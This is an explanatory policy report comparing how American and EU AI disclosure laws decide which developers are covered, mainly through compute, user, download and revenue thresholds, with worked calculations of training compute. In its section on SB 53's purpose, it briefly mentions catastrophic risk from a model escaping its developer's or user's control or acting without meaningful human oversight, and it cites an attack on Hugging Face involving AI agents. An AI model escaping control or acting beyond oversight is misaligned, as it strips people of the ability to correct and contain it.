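# Deciding Which AI Developers a Disclosure Law Covers: Compute, User and Risk Thresholds

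## What a definition of covered developers has to do, and the laws that contain one

An AI disclosure law requires companies that make or provide AI models to publish information about them or file it with a government agency. The information can cover a model's training data, the tests its developer ran, the dangers those tests revealed, or accidents after release. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains similar duties, and members of the US Congress have proposed several bills.

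Nearly all of these texts deal with foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can adapt to many tasks. The category includes the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but also much smaller ones. One federal bill sets the usual minimum at a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a model of that size runs on a laptop. University groups, hobbyists and small firms routinely make and modify such models. A law that covered everyone who does so would overwhelm its regulator with unnecessary filings.

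A disclosure law therefore needs a scope rule, which defines its covered entities, the people and companies bound by its duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out its law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state handles AI risk for years.

### H.R. 8094 as an example

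The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, is a good running example because it combines several kinds of test in one definition. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on 26 March 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), and the bill lapses if it has not passed by then.

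The bill leaves the detailed rules to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC would have a year from enactment to write them, and they would apply 90 days after it issued them. Companies would give some information to the FTC and some to the public. The required subjects include:

- the sources of the training data, how the company collected it, and whether the company keeps data from people's use of the model;
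- the model's intended purposes, known limitations, version, release date and knowledge cutoff;
- its results on standard benchmarks, and its precautions when users ask about any of twelve sensitive subjects, from medicine and hiring to biological weapons;
- the computing power that went into training and running it.

A company that broke the rules would face the same penalties as one that violated an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC would first have to give the company at least fourteen days' notice that it is a covered entity. The FTC normally has no jurisdiction over telephone carriers or nonprofits, which include some AI developers, but the bill would give it authority over both.

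A company is a covered entity if it provides a foundation model that meets any one of four tests:

- **Significant-risk test:** the model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could seriously endanger security, the economy, consumers, civil rights or public health.
- **User test:** the model has more than 10 million monthly users, including those who reach it through another company's product.
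- **Download test:** the model has more than 10 million monthly downloads, if users typically download it once.
- **Compute test:** its training took more than 10^26 operations.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules, mistakenly describes the unit as operations per second, which measures speed. A machine performing 10^18 operations per second would take a little over three years to reach 10^26 operations.

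### From a model to a company

Compute, users and downloads are facts about a model, but legal duties fall on a person or company. A definition therefore has to link the model to that person or company, and the drafters in Washington and Sacramento did this differently.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has considerably more obligations. H.R. 8094 instead places its duties on whoever provides the model or services from it, which need not be the company that trained it.

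A company that trains a model above the compute threshold and keeps it for its own staff becomes a frontier developer under California's SB 53 when training starts. If it is large, it must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the model's internal use. Under H.R. 8094, the same company would have no obligations for that model until it offered the model, or a service that runs on it, to someone else. SB 53 does not cover a company that has never trained a model but sells a popular app built on another firm's model. H.R. 8094 could well cover this one, but the company would only need to link to the original developer's disclosures and report its own significant changes.

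SB 53's risk duties concern a developer's *frontier* models, while H.R. 8094 directs the FTC to require information on "each foundation model provided by the entity". On a plain reading, a company with one chatbot model at 12 million monthly users and five specialist models with a few thousand users each would have to make disclosures for all six. The FTC might narrow this when it writes the rules, but a drafter who means to cover only the popular model should write that into the definition.

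### What makes a definition good

A definition of covered developers has to meet four requirements reasonably well. A company should be able to tell whether it is covered before its first duty falls due. Checking whether a company is covered should be cheap for both the company and the regulator. The definition should be hard to avoid. It should also cover the developers the legislature had in mind and exclude the others.

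SB 53 is unusually explicit about part of this list. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how early a person can tell whether the law will apply, how complicated it is to determine this, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify the answer.

H.R. 8094 has trouble meeting the timing requirement. The FTC's rules would have to improve transparency "before commercial deployment", but a model has no monthly user count until it is on the market. Suppose a company releases a model in January and it passes 10 million users in April. If that is the only test the model meets, the company had no duty in January, and by April it is too late to disclose before deployment. The compute test avoids this problem because a developer plans a large training run in advance and can forecast its size.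 SB 53 can therefore include developers who *intend* to use enough computing power to cross the line.

Making coverage easy to check is harder than it looks. A developer can work out its own training compute from its records, but those records are private. H.R. 8094 would require only covered companies to disclose the figure, so the disclosures would not help the FTC find a company that has wrongly concluded it is exempt. User numbers are somewhat more visible because companies often announce them. Of the four tests, the significant-risk test takes the most work to check, since someone has to measure what the model can do and then judge how dangerous that is.

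Companies have an incentive to stay just under any numerical threshold, and drafters have blocked the obvious ways of doing so. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer cannot escape the revenue test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. It also counts the compute used in later training, not just in the original training run. A test of what a model can do is harder to avoid by rearranging a company or a training run, but the developer usually knows most about the model's abilities, and a developer that would rather not be covered has little reason to look hard for dangerous abilities.

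The remaining aim is accuracy. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers developers the law was not meant for, and under-inclusive if it misses developers the law was meant for. Suppose legislators have six developers in mind, and their threshold covers eight, including five of the intended six. The law over-includes three developers and under-includes one. Raising the threshold might exclude the three, but it might also exclude one of the five. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a later bill, instructs officials to set thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest.

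These aims conflict. Facts that a company knows early and can count easily, such as planned compute, are only rough signs of danger, while facts that bear directly on danger come late, take a lot of work to establish and are open to dispute. California's legislature chose to rely on the first kind. In its findings, it said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

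H.R. 8094, by contrast, covers a company that meets any one of its tests, so each additional test can only add companies. The definition is therefore less likely to miss developers it should cover, at the risk of including some it shouldn't. Mistaken inclusion matters more when the duties are heavier. A smaller frontier developer in California mainly has to publish a short report giving such things as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and to report serious safety incidents, so covering one by mistake does little harm. Mistakenly subjecting a company to audits could do more. When a federal draft proposed audits, Patrick Hedger of the tech industry group NetChoice objected that they could put trade secrets at risk, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported.

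### The laws and bills compared

SB 53 was the first of the three state laws, and the other two borrow heavily from it. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined a large developer by compute. Amendments in March 2026 replaced that definition with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The amended law requires large frontier developers to file a statement with a state office, which publishes a list of those that have filed, so outsiders can at least see which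 developers are missing.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states, so its compute threshold is also 10^26. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same $500 million revenue figure and says many of the duties begin only in 2028. Illinois is the first state to require independent third-party safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

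Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. European authorities can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. CSIS concluded that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current US state law.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have worked on two texts about catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft of 2 June, which nobody has formally introduced. It would override state laws on AI model development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's frontier provisions closely track the state laws, but a company must have more than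 $50 million in revenue to be a frontier developer at all, whereas California sets no minimum.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. It sorts companies by their spending on AI as well as their revenue. A copy dated the day before its introduction gives the compute threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. The drafters evidently meant 10^26, but anyone copying these definitions should check the superscript.

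The newest text is California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator, reports in *RTFB* that the bill lowers the compute threshold to 10^25. Its strongest duties would fall on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Part of the motive, according to the same page, is that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents, was serious enough for SB 53 to require a report. A law that covers the right companies can still produce little information about them if its duties rarely apply.

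| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Other tests | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8094 (US House) | Introduced 26 March 2026; referred to committee | Over 10^26, as one of four alternatives | Significant risk; over 10 million monthly users; over 10 million monthly downloads | Disclosure to the FTC and the public about data, testing and limitations |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports |
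| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted; enforcement from January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties; model must have a link to New York | Much as in California, plus a filed ownership and contact statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; in effect 1 January 2027, many duties from 2028 | 10^26, following California | Revenue over $500 million for most duties | Much as in California, plus independent audits |
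| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk | Authorities can designate smaller models | Documentation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026; referred to two committees | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, *large*: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; *very large*: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Published safety framework and yearly audit; review by a licensed verifier for very large developers |
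| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 June 2026; not introduced | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million to be covered; over $500 million to count as large | Safety framework, model and incident reports, audits by licensed verifiers |
| California AB 1 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | 10^25 | Over $100 million a year in frontier AI research spending for the strongest duties | SB 53's duties, plus risk assessment before use, state-assigned evaluators and emergency orders |

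### Informing consumers and preventing catastrophes

The number 10^26 appears in six of the eight rows, which makes the laws look more alike than they are. H.R. 8094 is largely a consumer measure. *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the bill as helping people who rely on a model's answers about health, loans or housing, and artists who want to know whose work went into the training data. The bill's supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the charity Mental Health America.

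SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law's secondary aim, as Ziosi describes it, is to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency on similar grounds, as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

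The right test depends on the law's purpose. If the concern is that people act on unreliable answers, the harm grows with the number of people who use the model, so a user or download test roughly measures it. The amount of training compute matters little. For catastrophic risk, a model's capability matters much more than its number of users. One user with a capable enough model may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a developer can still lose control of a model it uses only internally. Training compute is a proxy for capability that developers can measure early.

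A test that doesn't suit a law's purpose covers the wrong developers. If SB 53 used a user test, a company with 30 million users on a small, dated chatbot would have to write a framework for managing catastrophes its model could not cause. A compute test in a purely consumer law would miss that chatbot but cover a model that only two thousand engineering firms use.

H.R. 8094 contains both kinds of test because its disclosures serve both purposes. The twelve sensitive subjects include loan decisions and education as well as chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. This choice is defensible, but it means that a company must report on weapons even if it is covered only for its popularity, and on home loans even if it is covered only for its compute. A drafter could avoid this by attaching each group of disclosures to its own test, but the definition would be longer and more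 complicated.

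## Counting training compute: which operations are included and how to add them up

H.R. 8094, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act all set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, but none gives a method for calculating a model's total. Developers use two standard methods. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on how it interprets the EU AI Act describe both and let developers choose. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide which operations to count and whose to include.

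### Counting from the model's size and data

The first method needs the number of parameters, P, and the number of training tokens, D. A token is a word or a piece of one. For an ordinary language model, training compute C is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The six is roughly the number of operations training performs per parameter for each token. The model first processes the token to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, derives the formula the same way.

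Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

D counts a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters is trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Using 61 billion instead would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

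In a mixture-of-experts model, P should include only the parameters used for each token. Many recent models have this design, in which the network contains many sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. This mistake is easy to make because the Commission defines P as the total number of parameters and limits the formula to dense models (those that use every parameter for every token) only in the sentence before.

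The word "operation" is also ambiguous, because chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one fused step. Epoch AI counts this step as two operations, to match how manufacturers report chip speeds, and the six in the formula is based on the same count. The three American texts don't specify which count to use, so a developer could argue for counting each fused step as one operation, which would halve its total. That argument would probably fail because the two-operation convention is so well established, but a drafter could rule it out in one sentence.

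### Counting from the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak number of operations per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieved. U is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for typical large training runs.

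Meta reported using about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. The H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic usual for training. With U at 40%, the total is about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16% above the result of the first method. The total is 3.3 × 10^25 with U at 30% and 5.5 × 10^25 with U at 50%, so someone who knows the chip-hours but has to guess U can be off by a quarter in either direction.

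Gaps of this size are normal. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. One reason is that the hardware method includes every operation the chips performed. For instance, developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, and the Commission does not require them to count the recalculation. The study proposes that developers report both figures and take the geometric mean. If the methods gave 8 × 10^25 and 1.12 × 10^26, the mean would be 9.5 × 10^25, just under the American threshold. If a law names no method, a developer in this position can choose the lower figure.

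The hardware method also goes wrong easily when a developer trains with low-precision numbers, because halving the bits per number typically doubles a chip's peak speed. DeepSeek did much of its training in 8-bit arithmetic and reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main run. Its chips have a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. If U is 40%, the 16-bit peak gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations and the 8-bit peak gives 7.6 × 10^24. The first method's 3.3 × 10^24 implies that the chips achieved only about 17% of their 8-bit peak, so the usual 40% would be far too high.

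Numerical precision doesn't affect whether an operation counts. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever the number format, and the American texts cover "integer or floating-point" operations, so a developer can't avoid coverage by switching to integers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the formula's factor of six could fall to as little as 0.16 for one experimental design, which replaces most multiplications with very simple steps. But they derive that number from the energy each step uses, whereas the laws count operations.

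### What 10^26 operations means in chips and money

An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that speed:

- 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours;
- 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days;
- 16,000 chips, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, would need six months;
- a single chip would need about 7,900 years.

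A chip that is twice as fast halves all of these figures.

A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million for every dollar of hourly rent per chip, or $139 million at $2 an hour and $208 million at $3. These prices are only illustrations, since rents depend on the chip, the length of the contract and the date. The totals leave out salaries, experiments and failed runs.

New York's original RAISE Act applied to a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million in compute, or if its developer had trained it on the outputs of such a model, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). On the figures above, a run just over 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million if a chip rents for less than $1.44 an hour. As hardware improved to do more operations per dollar, the cost condition would have exempted more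 models above 10^26. Amendments in March 2026 removed both the cost condition and the clause on models trained on another model's outputs.

### Whose operations count

Companies often fine-tune a model that another developer has trained, meaning they train it further. The statutes differ on whether the original developer's operations count toward the second company's total.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by the total compute used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This definition does not require the same company to have done both. The definition of a frontier *developer*, however, covers someone who trains such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the law's compute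 threshold, which seems to refer to the company's own operations.

Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and company B licenses it and adds 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. On the natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used more than 10^26 operations itself, and so nobody has to publish anything about the model. B might still worry that A's operations count as its own, because the specification B must meet counts the original run. But on that reading, a three-person startup that made a material change to a frontier model would also be a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies.

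The same doubt arises in New York because the state's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's wording almost unchanged.

H.R. 8094 has a different ambiguity, about whose operations count. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a provider meets the compute test if its model's training took more than 10^26 operations, "including computing used by the entity" for the original run and for any later modifications "the entity applies". If "including" introduces examples, as it usually does in statutes, operations count no matter who ran them. B in the example above would then meet the test, and so would a company that sold access to someone else's frontier model without changing it. If the phrase limits the count to the provider's own operations, neither would.

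The broader reading seems better because the bill places its duties on providers, whether or not they trained the model, and has a special rule for a covered entity whose model builds on another's. This isn't conclusive, since such an entity could also be covered because of its user numbers. A drafter who wants the broad reading could write "by any person", and one who wants the narrow reading could replace "including" with "counting only".

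California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The European Commission uses a proportion instead. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other. The Commission generally presumes a model to be general-purpose at 10^23, a figure that Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave as current in July 2026. The new provider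 only has to document the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the company takes on the heavier duties. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts (European Commission, *General FAQ*), but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The table applies these rules to a company that modifies another's model.

| Original training | Added by the second company | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | H.R. 8094, compute test | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU guidelines |
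|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Frontier model, but the company is probably not a frontier developer | Met only if others' operations count | Fine-tuning rule does not apply, as the original is below 10^26 | Not a new provider; a third is 3 × 10^25 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | Same | Same | New covered model if the cost exceeds $10 million | Not a new provider; a third is 10^26 |
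| 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | Not a frontier model | Not met | Not covered | New provider; a third is 1.1 × 10^24 |

The European rule produces an odd result in the last two rows, where the company that used 2 × 10^24 operations becomes a provider and the one that used twenty times as many does not. The Commission reasons that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat large and small models unequally. That makes sense for detecting how much a model has changed, but less sense for finding companies with the resources to comply.

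Both approaches miss important modifications that use little compute. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built its Tülu 405B model on Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues calculate that one stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers, took about 5 × 10^20 operations. This was roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, yet it raised the model's average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain is modest, but Erben and colleagues warn that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that bear on systemic risk.

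### Operations the wording leaves in doubt

The American texts list the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but don't define what belongs to each. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

**Reinforcement learning rollouts.** In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and training reinforces what worked. Generating a rollout takes about two operations per parameter per token, since there is no backward step, but a developer may generate far more tokens than it trains on. In an extreme case, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used about 540 times as much compute to generate each move for training as to train on it, based on figures from Erben and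 colleagues. They would count the rollouts because the program produced them for its own training and they would be much less useful to another model. The American wording, "computing for" reinforcement learning, probably covers rollouts too, since reinforcement learning can't happen without them.

**Synthetic data.** Developers also use existing models to generate training data. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this data, including any the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Under the American texts, a developer could argue that generating the data was not part of the "original training run" because it happened before the run began.

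When a developer distils a model, meaning it trains the model on a stronger model's outputs, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the stronger model. A developer could therefore spend 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model and another 5 × 10^24 distilling it into a small one, and the small model would be at a twentieth of the American compute threshold and half of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer would still be a frontier developer in California because it trained the large model, but a different company that distilled the large model would not be.

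**Abandoned runs.** Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues count experiments whose results the developer discards. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the same convention of counting only the compute used to train the final version. The American texts are consistent with this, since they refer to the compute used to train a particular model. An abandoned run can still matter in California, where a developer becomes covered when it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. SB 53 does not make clear whether the developer stays covered if it abandons that run partway through.

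**Merged models.** When a developer combines the parameters of several models into one, the Commission adds up the compute used for all of them. Erben and colleagues specify that any shared ancestor counts once. For example, suppose two specialist models share a base that took 6 × 10^25 operations, and their further training took 1.5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. The merged model's total is 9.5 × 10^25, whereas counting the base twice would give 1.55 × 10^26. If the developer keeps the models separate and sends each question to the most suitable one, Erben and colleagues would not add their compute together.

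These choices can determine whether a law applies. In a hypothetical case, a developer uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to write some of the training data for a model with 200 billion active parameters.

| Item | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training on 45 trillion tokens | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4.5 × 10^13) | 5.4 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning updates on 20 trillion tokens | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) | 2.4 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
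| Generating 60 trillion tokens of rollouts | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.02 × 10^26 |
| Generating 20 trillion tokens of private synthetic data | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.18 × 10^26 |
| An abandoned earlier run | As recorded | 3 × 10^25 | 1.48 × 10^26 |

A developer that counted only the training itself would report 7.8 × 10^25 operations and consider itself exempt in California and New York. Adding the rollouts puts the total above the threshold in both states. The Commission's rules exclude the abandoned run and give a total of 1.18 × 10^26. What gets counted hardly matters in Europe, because the main training alone is more than five times the EU's threshold. An American legislature could avoid most of this dispute by stating that the total includes compute used to generate outputs that the model trains on.

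### Who can check the figure

Developers have the best information about their training compute, but even their figures are approximate. EU providers should estimate compute before the main training starts and notify the Commission's AI Office if the estimate exceeds 10^25, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. The running time and the share of peak speed the chips will reach are still forecasts then, so the Commission accepts an error of up to 30% and asks developers to document their assumptions. SB 53, the RAISE Act and H.R. 8094 specify no margin. With a 30% error, a reported 8 × 10^25 could be 1.04 × 10^26, so a prudent developer would treat anything above about 7.5 × 10^25 as possibly exceeding 10^26 and keep a running total as it adds reinforcement learning.

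Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out of their detailed accounts minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total. This saves work when a model is far from the threshold, but it is too generous near the threshold, because a developer that itemised 8.5 × 10^25 operations could have used as many as 1.06 × 10^26.

A regulator needs access to the records to do better than this. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An official who has the chip-hours, chip type, parameters and tokens can run both formulas and ask about any large gap. Cloud companies could confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but Erben and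 colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives authorities a right to that data. They doubt that anyone can find undeclared training runs comprehensively without new laws or international agreements.

Employees may know how much compute a developer really used. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against certain staff who report a violation. But if a company claims to be below 10^26 operations and these staff report that it is above, SB 53 protects them only if they are right. California's general whistleblower law may protect them either way.

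Anyone outside the company that trained a model has to estimate its training compute. Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence. For each grade, the true value should fall within a set range 90% of the time: within a factor of three of the estimate for "Confident", ten for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, which rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time, is graded "Speculative".

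A "Confident" estimate of 2 × 10^26 means anything from about 7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26, so it can't establish that a model is over the American threshold. A "Likely" estimate would have to exceed 10^27 to do so. A regulator can use such estimates to decide which companies to ask, but not to prove a violation.

When a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI can infer a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use the same relationship between scores and compute to look for developers that under-report. This check would flag a distilled model even if its developer had reported honestly, because distilled models perform unusually well for the compute used to train them.

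## Why legislators chose 10^26 operations

The figure of 10^26 operations entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies developing powerful general-purpose models to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of their safety tests. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models this covered and to update the definition regularly (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a temporary threshold that most American AI bills now use.

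### How the figure spread

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California legislators had already used the figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and it would have required much more than disclosure. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill, developers would have needed an outside auditor and the ability to shut a model down completely, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

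In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and also leaves out smaller models, but imposes very different duties.

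In January 2025, the Biden administration also used the figure in an export rule. The rule required a licence to export the parameters of the most advanced models, which ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes as those trained with "10^26 or more" operations. The licence requirement covered only closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule gave exporters 120 days from publication to comply with most of it (BIS, 2025). In May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

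By the time SB 53 reached the Assembly committee in July 2025, both federal measures were gone and the number remained in state bills. The committee's analysis notes that the threshold matches one in SB 1047 and is ten times the EU's, but gives no derivation for it. The July draft also treated 10^26 as temporary, because the state's Attorney General would have set the definition by regulation from January 2027. The enacted law replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, so the figure now stays until the legislature changes it. New York's RAISE Act and H.R. 8094 also use 10^26, and H.R. 8094 pairs it with a risk test worded much like the executive order's.

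Legislators did not copy the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO Screening DNA Synthesis and Biorisk* points out that this put such models under closer oversight than general-purpose ones. The order set it lower because a specialised model might help someone make a biological weapon even if it were far smaller than a chatbot.

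Tim Fist, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supported the lower line in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of expert notes on the order. He cited a well-known experiment in which researchers made a drug-discovery AI system search for toxic molecules instead. The experiment illustrates the worry behind the lower line but matches the line's test less well, because the system worked with chemical compounds, not biological sequences.

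Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so many more groups can afford to train them. Their abilities also depend more on data quality, and there is less evidence that they improve predictably with compute. SB 53, the RAISE Act and H.R. 8094 have no separate biological threshold. They also apply only to foundation models, so a model trained only on protein sequences would probably not be covered by their compute thresholds, whatever its size.

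### What 10^26 meant in 2023

Within days of the order, Paul Scharre of CNAS wrote that administration officials had described the 10^26 threshold as a way to capture future systems and leave out existing ones. According to leaked information, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was trained with around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, though OpenAI had not published the figure.

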